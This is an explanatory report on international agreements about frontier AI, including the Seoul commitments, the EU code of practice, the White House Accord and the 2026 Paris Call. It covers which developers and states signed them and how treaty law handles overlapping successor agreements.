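# Successor agreements on frontier AI and the developers that stay outside them

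## Which agreements on frontier AI exist, and who has stayed out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers are the companies and other bodies that train them. Since November 2023, governments and developers have made a series of agreements on how to test these models, report accidents with them and keep them under human control. A small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Each new agreement has gone ahead without some of these developers or without their home state (the state where they are based and whose law governs them).

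The agreements also follow one another quickly, and leaders and companies signed three between 21 September and 9 November 2026. A successor agreement is a later arrangement that replaces, amends or adds to an earlier one on the same subject, called the older agreement, whether or not either has legal force. There are decades of experience with successors to treaties on trade, ozone, climate and arms, and with the states that stay outside them, but only about three years of experience with agreements on AI, nearly all of it with texts that no court could enforce.

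### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. A state usually signs first, which shows that it intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then consents to the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament, and becomes a party once the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out these rules and provides that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to them. Developers cannot be parties because they are not states. A treaty affects them only when their home state, or a state where they sell, turns it into domestic law.

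Leaders sign a political declaration because it is not a treaty. No parliament has to vote on it, and no court can enforce it against a government. A government that ignores its own declaration faces embarrassment and may lose the goodwill of the other signatories. A company pledge is even weaker in one respect, since the next chief executive can drop it, but it covers the people who train the models. It can also gain some legal force indirectly, for instance where consumer law forbids a company to mislead its customers.

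The treaty in this field is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, including to non-European states. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Signatories that have not ratified it are not parties. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence or most research. It sets no capability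 limits and does not require models to be tested for dangerous abilities before release, so even wide ratification would leave most questions about frontier AI unresolved.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first text devoted to those questions. Twenty-eight states, including the United States and China, signed it at a summit in England, along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models carry particular risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that they would build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. None of them took on a duty that an outsider could check. Developers attended the summit but were not parties to the declaration.

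At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. A few more joined later. In its framework, each developer would set thresholds, meaning levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it meant to stay below them. If no safeguard was good enough, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each developer picks its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, so two signatories can both keep their word and behave quite differently. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

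The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved to other subjects. About sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt more with access, jobs and energy use than with severe risk. The United States and the United Kingdom, both of which had signed at Bletchley, refused. Their refusal had no direct effect on developers because the statement was non-binding and placed few demands on them. But it showed that the United States, home to most leading developers, was prepared to stay out of a statement that China had joined.

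Unlike the other agreements in this sequence, the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a statute. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers that sign this chapter commit to writing a risk framework, reporting to the EU's AI Office on each such model before it reaches the market, and reporting serious incidents. Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the Act, so they are outsiders in a narrower sense than those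 that stay out of the other agreements.

In New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government announced further voluntary commitments by frontier developers to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve the evaluation of models across languages and cultures. Neither commitment addresses dangerous capabilities, so they do little to show who accepts limits on frontier AI.

### September 2026

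Severe risk returned to the agenda on 21 September 2026, when leaders from more than twenty countries issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. This political appeal for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems has no legal force. France was not among the signatories at the launch, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted a meeting on the same subject and produced its own text.

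Eight days after the Call, six companies signed the White House Accord. Ecorazzi's *Tech giants agree to voluntary AI safety rules* (2026) lists executives of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, as do larger outlets. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) quotes the announcement's phrase "morally binding". The accord has no legal force.

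*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text himself. His company, Meta, is a member of the accord, so he would have written the terms for outside audits of his own company. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

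### What the Paris Call contains

The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants, many by video, including the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the European Union, which has the only detailed binding rules for these models among the participants' jurisdictions, had no official representative on the list.

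States, companies and civil-society groups signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which makes it both a political declaration and a company pledge. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* calls it a non-binding communiqué, and nothing in its wording suggests otherwise. The declaration has three parts.

In the opening part, all signatories agree to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with loss of control over a model. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. If they follow through, this would be a real gain, since developers currently report their tests in forms that are hard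 to compare.

The middle part, on responsibility, contains most of the developers' commitments. They will disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks are known. They will also set up ways to shut a model down, and this duty covers training and internal use, well before any customer sees the model. That extension is probably the most useful phrase in the document, given how many of this year's incidents began in developers' own test and training runs. The commitment to independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which gives a developer that dislikes outside testing considerable room to avoid it.

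Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for stripping the safeguards out of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are available. They "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers. Governments recognise a need for clear liability when AI causes large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

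In the last part, on warnings, signatories want governments and companies to classify incidents the same way and quickly share news of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents. They promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to create a new body for this work.

The Paris Call drew two criticisms within about a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power, and observed that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up. The wording supports both criticisms, since it includes no timetable, no body to check compliance and no consequence for a signatory that does nothing. Seoul at least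 set a date by which each developer had to publish a document.

One passage could constrain the signatories. It commits them to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The strength of this commitment depends on the authority. Mistral, in France, faces demanding standards under EU law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, which did not sign and whose government prefers self-policing. Their commitment covers only the standards that American authorities choose to adopt and those of the foreign markets in which they operate.

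### Who signed in Paris

This ought to be a simple matter, but two governments that signed have published different lists.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list includes four civil-society organisations, one of which is LawZero, researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* and Stanciuc give the same counts of states and companies.

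The latest official list is the Dutch government's, published on Government.nl and dated 10 November. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six states, making nine, and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

The longer list of states is doubtful because it includes Japan. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that his government had held back from the document and did not want to prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* also reports that Japan decided not to sign. The Dutch seem to have copied the list of countries whose leaders attended. The French presidency named eight such countries in a statement reported by ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*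 (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. With France, the host, these are the same nine countries as on the Dutch list.

That leaves the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) covers what the prime minister said in the meeting but does not mention a signature. Six states is therefore the safer count for 9 and 10 November. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, so the number can grow.

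The published versions differ in wording. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits verification. Verification, meaning some way for others to check that a signatory does what it promised, is the most contested item in any agreement on dangerous technology. In a treaty, such a discrepancy would need a formal correction, but this text is informal and the discrepancy has no legal effect.

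### Developers against the four texts

The two official lists agree on the large developers, so the dispute over states does not affect the table below. The Seoul column includes companies that joined after the summit. The EU column follows the European Commission's August 2025 list, which may have changed since. The White House column is as of the signing on 29 September 2026, and the Paris column is as of the Dutch list of 10 November 2026.

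| Developer | Home state | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | White House Accord (Sept 2026) | Paris Call (Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Yes | No | Yes | No |
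| xAI | United States | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | China | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No | No |

The Seoul agreement is the oldest of the four and has the widest membership. Eight of these nine developers signed it, including a Chinese one, while four signed in Paris. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are in all four agreements.

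Developers also split over the two texts of autumn 2026. Google, Meta and xAI joined the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft and Mistral did the reverse. Every American or European developer in the table has therefore signed something recent, but the promises differ. Signatories of one text promise an auditor and a board committee, and signatories of the other promise disclosure and shutdown mechanisms. Fewer developers are covered by a common set of rules than in 2024, even though a count of signatures alone would suggest that cooperation has spread.

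A "no" in the table may mean that the company refused, that it was never invited or that a decision is still pending. Meta publicly refused the EU code. Microsoft attended the White House meeting and left without signing. We can infer very little from a "no" in the White House column for Mistral and the two Chinese firms, because all six signatories of that accord are American companies. In November the press reported only that Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, which does not establish that they turned it down.

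### Three kinds of outsider

It is tempting to lump all these absences together, but a remedy for one will often do nothing for another.

A developer can refuse to join a voluntary agreement, as Meta has with the EU code and Microsoft with the White House Accord. The company can reverse that decision quickly, but anyone who wants it to join has to persuade or pressure the company itself, even when its home state is willing to join or is already a member.

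A developer can also be outside an agreement because its home state is not a party to the treaty. The company's own wishes then matter little. If a treaty on frontier AI came into force without China, DeepSeek could follow every rule in it and still have no seat, and no Chinese authority would have a treaty duty to inspect it. Because no binding agreement on frontier models exists, this kind of outsider is mostly a future problem. But most of the evidence on successor agreements comes from trade and environmental treaties, where outsiders are usually of this kind, which is one reason to be careful in applying lessons from those treaties to frontier AI.

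Some states have also refused to join, including the United States and the United Kingdom in February 2025 and Japan in November 2026. A state that refuses keeps its regulators and intelligence out of the arrangement, and no company can make up for their absence. Under a treaty, its refusal would also keep out every developer on its territory.

Companies can sign voluntary texts even when their governments do not, as the Paris Call shows. The United States did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Japan did not sign either, but the Tokyo company Sakana AI is a signatory on the Canadian list. This lets companies accept restraints that their governments would never negotiate, but nobody with legal power over these companies has promised to make them keep their word. Until some other authority takes an interest, the participation of a developer whose home state has not signed is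 only nominal.

### China and the United States

Chinese firms have stayed out most consistently, but some have made safety commitments at home. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, and several of these resemble the ones made in Seoul. The Chinese government signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris summit statement. No agreement on frontier models includes the governments and leading developers of both China and the United States.

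The American and Chinese governments have also talked directly, outside the agreements described so far. Their officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement covers one narrow use of AI and does not limit what developers may train. Such a dialogue has no membership open to others and sets no standard for developers. It might still matter more than the larger agreements, because a limit accepted by both Washington and Beijing would cover the home states of eight of the nine developers in the table.

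China, through Premier Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai. The Chinese government presented it as a forum open to all, with an emphasis on coordinating rules and standards and helping developing countries share in the technology. Unlike the European and American initiatives, it would have a permanent seat and secretariat. Depending on who joined, it could bring Chinese developers into common standards or create separate ones. The proposal contained no specific limits on frontier models.

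### The next text

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the UK's presidency of the G20 to seek another successor agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. Humans must be able to tell when an AI system goes wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks; and the public must have reason to be confident that AI is used for good and kept out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

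Much of this overlaps with Paris, but the participants would differ. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, none of which is among the six states that signed in November. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the aim is a signature at the November 2027 summit. The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

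## Does a new agreement replace the old one, or do both apply?

If governments and developers sign a Manchester Compact in November 2027, many of them will already have made promises in Seoul, Washington or Paris. Some of the new promises will probably repeat the old ones, and a few may contradict them. International law has detailed rules on which text applies when treaties overlap, but it has no such rules for pledges and declarations, which make up nearly all the AI agreements so far. An old promise may therefore lapse once nobody insists on it.

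### The rules for treaties

The rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and France never signed. Most of the convention's rules apply to both countries anyway. LegaCarta's online guide, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the convention as a codification of customary law, meaning practices that states already followed and regarded as binding.

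Replacing a treaty outright is hard if any of its parties stays out of the new one. Under Article 59, an older treaty ends when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject, provided that they meant the later treaty to govern the matter or that the two are too incompatible to apply together. If forty states are in the older treaty and only thirty-nine join the successor, the older treaty survives, and the thirty-nine still owe the fortieth what they promised it. Article 54 also lets the parties end a treaty under its own termination clause or by unanimous consent, which the fortieth state can refuse to give. A treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect (Article 55).

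So states often find themselves with two live treaties on one subject. Article 30 settles which of them applies, in this order:

1. The United Nations Charter comes first. If a treaty conflicts with a duty under the Charter, such as the duty to carry out a Security Council decision, the Charter prevails.
2. Next comes any clause in which the parties settled the matter themselves. If a treaty provides that it is subject to another one, the other one prevails.
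3. If there is no such clause and every party to the older treaty has joined the later one, the older treaty still applies, but only where it is compatible with the later one.
4. If some parties to the older treaty have stayed out of the later one, the answer depends on which two states are dealing with each other. Two states that are in both treaties follow the later one and the compatible parts of the older one. If only one of the two is in both, the treaty they have in common governs.

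A national court with two conflicting statutes can usually apply the higher or the newer one. The legal commentary *Article 30* points out that international law has no central legislator and no complete hierarchy, which makes conflicts between treaties much harder to resolve. The article itself ranks two treaties only between particular states and leaves both valid.

Article 30 also covers only treaties "relating to the same subject-matter", and lawyers disagree about what that means. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the convention, was still debating a version about "treaties having incompatible provisions" in May 1966, according to its United Nations (1966) records. The final wording leaves it unclear whether Article 30 covers some real conflicts. For example, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada restricts governments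 from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, with an exception for regulators investigating a specific case. A future treaty that required routine inspection of frontier models could conflict with that clause. Article 30 would apply if two treaties share a subject whenever performing one interferes with performing the other, but not on the narrower view that a trade agreement and a safety treaty have different subjects.

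Parties can also amend the existing treaty instead of replacing it. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies where the treaty has no amendment procedure of its own. Every state that has consented to the treaty must be notified of the proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. The original text continues to govern relations between a party that rejects the amendment and all the others, so both versions can stay in force for years. A state that joins later is bound by the amended version unless it declares otherwise, but the original still governs its relations with any party that rejected the amendment.

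Article 41 lets a smaller group change a treaty among its own members. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits this, the other parties must keep all their rights and take on no extra burden, and the change must not undermine the treaty's basic purpose. The group must also notify the others in advance. A study group of the International Law Commission accepted in 2006 that some members of the World Trade Organization could restrict trade among themselves on this basis, according to *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006). In 2015, however, the WTO's appeal judges held in a dispute between Guatemala and Peru that members must use the WTO's procedures for waivers, amendments and regional deals and could not rely on Article 41 instead. The drafters of an AI treaty could add a sentence that prohibits such changes or permits them more broadly.

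### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are in both an older and a newer treaty on frontier AI, while C is only in the older one and D only in the newer one. The older treaty requires each party to share the results of its model evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it is) with all other parties. The newer treaty forbids sharing these results with any state outside it. Such a ban would have a reasonable motive, since a report on exactly how a model helps with a cyberattack is also useful to attackers. Even the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish only non-sensitive findings.

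| Pair | Treaty that governs | What the two states owe each other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Newer treaty, plus the compatible parts of the older one | They share results with each other and must keep them from C |
| A and C | Older treaty | They share results with each other |
| B and C | Older treaty | They share results with each other |
| A and D | Newer treaty | They must keep results from C |
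| B and D | Newer treaty | They must keep results from C |
| C and D | Neither | Nothing under these treaties |

A now evaluates a new model, and C asks for the results. Sharing them would break A's promise to B and D, but refusing would break its promise to C. Article 30 clearly determines which treaty applies between each pair of states, but A still can't satisfy all of them because one treaty requires what the other forbids. B could demand that A keep the results secret, although this would be slightly awkward because B has promised its own results to C. D's objection is more straightforward, since D never promised C anything and joined on the understanding that outsiders would see nothing.

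In conclusions published by the United Nations in 2006, the study group found that a state in A's position has separate obligations to each side and risks being held responsible for breaching one of the treaties, unless the states concerned agree otherwise. There is no general rule for which treaty the state should honour. If A refuses C, and the breach is serious enough, C may be able to suspend the older treaty in its dealings with A and stop sending A its own results. A and C would then both know less about dangerous models than they did before the newer treaty existed.

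A might reply that the secrecy rule should prevail because it is more specific than the general duty to share. International lawyers often prefer the more specific rule. Koskenniemi's *Fragmentation of international law*, the study group's full report, treats this principle separately from the rule on earlier and later treaties, and the two can conflict. The study group also recognised exceptions, including cases where the specific rule would harm third parties that benefit from the general one, as it would harm C here. A cannot rely on Article 41 either, because A and B would be changing the older treaty in a way that takes away C's right to the results.

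A has better options before it joins the newer treaty. It could insist on a clause making that treaty subject to the older one, but then C would keep receiving everything and D might lose interest. It could persuade C to join or to give up its right. It could also leave the older treaty first. If that treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows A to leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and A must give at least twelve months' notice. If A gave notice on 1 January 2028, it would still have to share its results with C throughout 2028, and a developer could release several new models in that time.

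The table does not include the developer that built the model. The developer must obey A's law, whatever A decides. If it also does business in C and D, their regulators may give it opposite orders, and the Vienna rules do not protect a company from that.

Most overlaps are milder than this one. If an older treaty allows thirty days to report an accident and a newer one allows two, A can comply with both by reporting within two days. Serious conflicts between agreements on frontier AI are most likely to concern confidentiality and exports, where one group of states may want to withhold what another group has a right to receive.

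### Four ways to design a successor

Negotiators can prevent much of this trouble by stating in the text how the new treaty relates to the old one. The precedents below use four different designs.

**Compulsory exit.** When delegates from more than fifty states met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for civil aviation, two older treaties already covered the subject, one from Paris in 1919 and the other from Havana in 1928. Article 80 of the Chicago Convention requires every party to give notice of withdrawal from these treaties as soon as the new convention takes effect, and replaces both of them between its own parties. Article 82 addresses A's problem by requiring a party with conflicting obligations to a non-party to take immediate steps to obtain its release from them. Governments later used a comparable method to move from GATT, the postwar trade agreement, to the World Trade Organization.

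Compulsory exit from the old agreement gives everyone one set of rules, but it only works if the new agreement is at least as good. The Chicago delegates could be fairly confident of that, since the war had transformed aviation and the older rules were out of date. States also had a strong reason to join because each controlled its own airspace and could refuse foreign aircraft. No government has comparable control over a model whose weights anyone can download. Older company commitments on AI can also be stronger than newer ones. Developers promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds, and the Paris Call contains no equivalent promise. If joining a Manchester Compact required renouncing the Seoul commitments, its signatories might promise less than before.

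An old agreement can stay in force alongside a new one. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised states, while under the Paris Agreement of 2015 all parties set their own targets. The negotiators in Paris did not end Kyoto or ask anyone to leave it. Kyoto's second round of limits ran from 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that created it needed 144 acceptances and took effect only on 31 December 2020, the day the round finished. Kyoto is still in force, but governments have not agreed on a third round, so it no longer limits anyone's emissions.

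The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement rarely conflict, because the same emission cut can count towards both. Keeping both meant governments didn't need unanimous consent to abolish Kyoto, and the main drawback is duplicate meetings and paperwork. Of the possible designs, this is the closest to what has happened so far with frontier AI. However, the climate treaties share a parent convention, a secretariat and much of their reporting system. The AI texts are sponsored by different governments, and no common office records which promises still apply, so an AI agreement could fall out of use, as Kyoto did, without anyone noticing when.

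The Berne Convention of 1886 gives authors strong copyright protection abroad. In 1952, governments created the Universal Copyright Convention for states that found Berne too demanding, including the United States. Berne's members worried that some of them would switch to the easier treaty, so they added a rule that if a state left Berne, its authors could not claim protection under the new convention in any Berne country. Between two Berne members, Berne would continue to apply.

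The safeguard deterred states from leaving Berne, because a state that left would lose protection for its authors in many of their best markets. Developing countries, which wanted cheaper access to textbooks, felt the clause trapped them in Berne, and governments relaxed it for them in 1971. The United States joined Berne in 1989, and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property incorporated most of Berne's rules a few years later. After that, the less strict convention had little practical effect.

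A similar clause could stop developers from using an undemanding new pledge as an excuse to abandon an older one, but signatories would need a benefit they could safely withhold as a penalty. Berne members could refuse protection to one country's authors without harming their own. The main benefit that signatories of an AI safety agreement offer each other is early warning of accidents and attacks. Withholding a warning from a developer that had abandoned its Seoul commitments might endanger its customers, who may well live in the signatories' own countries.

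The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can change it in two ways without replacing it. To tighten limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an adjustment, if it has majorities among both developing and developed countries. The adjustment then applies to every party, including those that voted against it. To add a new group of chemicals, the parties need an amendment, which applies only to states that ratify it. They adopted one at Kigali in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate.

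This division would suit frontier AI fairly well. Parties could vote to revise technical details, such as the computing threshold above which a model needs testing, and require ratification only for new kinds of obligation. Similarly, the European Commission can already update the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new statute. But a vote can bind the minority only under a binding treaty. The ozone negotiators also had only a short list of chemicals to regulate, which governments could measure by the tonne. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let two-thirds of other states set limits for its developers.

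The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only existing AI treaty, differs greatly from the ozone model because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Article 27, on other treaties, mostly follows the parallel design. Parties that already have an agreement on the same matters may keep applying it to each other, as long as they do so consistently with the convention's object and purpose. The article covers agreements that parties have already made, so a later treaty on frontier AI would need its own clause on how the two relate, or the Vienna rules would apply.

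Article 27 also lets EU members apply EU rules to each other, but they must apply the convention in full to its other parties. If the EU and its partners ratify, France would deal with the Netherlands under the AI Act and with the United Kingdom under the convention. A government can comply with both because the convention sets broad principles and the Act sets detailed duties. This would be harder if a future treaty gave the United Kingdom a right to information that EU law required France to keep confidential.

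### When neither text is binding

The Vienna rules do not apply to the Paris Call, because it is not a treaty. International courts have occasionally held a state to a public promise made outside any treaty, as the International Court of Justice did in 1974 with France's announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court relied on France's intention to bind itself, and the doctrine concerns states, so it would not apply to a developer's pledge.

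The wording of the Paris Call is therefore the best available evidence of what its signatories meant. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the Call as the first text to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. The text is more modest, since the signatories state in the version on Government.nl that earlier efforts "have laid the groundwork", and they name the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process among them. The Hiroshima process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

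The rest of the document also builds on existing arrangements. The common framework for evaluations is to be one "building on existing frameworks", and rapid alerts are to build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. On reporting, the signatories see value in "strengthening existing reporting arrangements". They do not announce that they are ending or replacing any earlier text, or release anyone from an earlier promise, so in treaty terms this would be parallel operation.

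The 2025 Paris summit took the same approach with a longer list. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025) acknowledges UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. Diplomats find such lists easy to agree on because they require no concessions, but a list of a dozen initiatives gives no guidance on which one to follow when they differ.

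Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but not the Paris Call. Going by the texts, their Seoul promises still apply. The Seoul document has no expiry date, and its signatories did not make it conditional on joining later agreements. Its one deadline, for publishing a safety framework, has passed, but the promise not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks has no end date.

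In practice, a company could let the Seoul commitments lapse fairly easily. The text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. A developer could use that freedom to rewrite its framework until very little remained, and no signatory is responsible for objecting. A treaty has a depositary, a government or international body that keeps the official text and tells the other parties who has joined or left. Nobody does this with any authority for the Seoul commitments, so a signatory can abandon its promise without formally notifying anyone.

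OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris agreement as well as the older one, so critics can hold them to both. The two texts are compatible, because a developer can disclose its model's risks and also refuse to deploy the model if those risks are too high. But ministers and journalists will remember the newer text, and a developer under pressure to release a model would have strong reason to cite it instead of the older one. Paris could then become the only agreement that anyone checks, even if the older one is never repealed.

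The drafters of the Manchester Compact could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that signatories of earlier commitments remain committed to them, whether or not they sign the compact. A developer could still break those commitments, but it could no longer claim that they had lapsed.

### One regime or several

Political scientists call this kind of overlap a "regime complex". *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) describes it as a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. In the paper's case, separate bodies for farming, biodiversity, patents and trade had all made rules on who owns seeds and genes. Negotiators usually worked around rules that already existed elsewhere, and governments that disliked a rule in one body tried to create a contrary one in another.

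AI governance quickly became crowded. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts forty-nine proposals for new bodies. It also notes that states have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions and make non-binding agreements, trends often underestimated in proposals for new organisations. Small clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often move faster because their members already agree on much. When formal negotiations stall, informal standards from these clubs can fill part of the gap.

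Overlapping rules complicate incident reporting. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights, a developer that has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a first report within five days, the deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's 2025 law on frontier AI generally allows fifteen days, and it treats stolen weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The developer therefore needs two reporting procedures with different definitions of an incident, and a regulator comparing figures from the two places might wrongly conclude that incidents are more common in Europe. The Paris signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents, which would remove much of this problem while leaving both sets of rules in place.

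Requiring companies to report to several authorities also has a benefit, because one may act on a report that another ignores. But there is little to gain from making a company describe the same event in incompatible terms, particularly in the first days, when its engineers are trying to contain the damage.

Another common worry is forum shopping, in which a government or company chooses the body whose rules suit it best. History suggests that the chosen body is not always the one with the weakest rules. In the 1980s the United States and its allies were unhappy with the UN's intellectual-property agency, where developing countries had more influence and enforcement was weak. They wanted more protection for their own industries, so they moved the subject into trade negotiations and obtained stricter rules that they could enforce with trade sanctions (Helfer 2004, *Regime Shifting*).

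On AI, the most powerful states have mostly wanted fewer constraints on their developers, so the same freedom could well lead towards weaker rules. The evidence from autumn 2026 is thin, though. Google, Meta and xAI chose the White House Accord over the Paris Call, but it is not obvious which of the two requires less. Microsoft made the opposite choice, even though it has as much commercial interest in light rules as the others.

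A single regime with one membership would remove the A–B–C–D problem, and small states that cannot staff five negotiations could follow one. But it would also give every important member a veto over its contents, and if it made a bad decision, there would be no other regime to turn to. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed these points against the history of other international bodies. They found that a well-designed central body could do better than a scattered system, but that being stuck with a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, were more favourable to loose arrangements, which they thought could adapt more easily when interests differ and the future is uncertain.

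Both conditions hold for frontier AI, and for most of the subject several agreements seem preferable at present. A single text that the United States, China and the European Union can all accept could take years to negotiate, and it might well be as vague as the vaguest paragraphs of the Paris Call. Even governments that favour cooperation want room for differences. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued at the Paris meeting for closer exchanges on risk assessment but added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Separate rules can coexist with shared technical work, and the Paris signatories already look to an international network of measurement and evaluation bodies to make test results comparable across countries.

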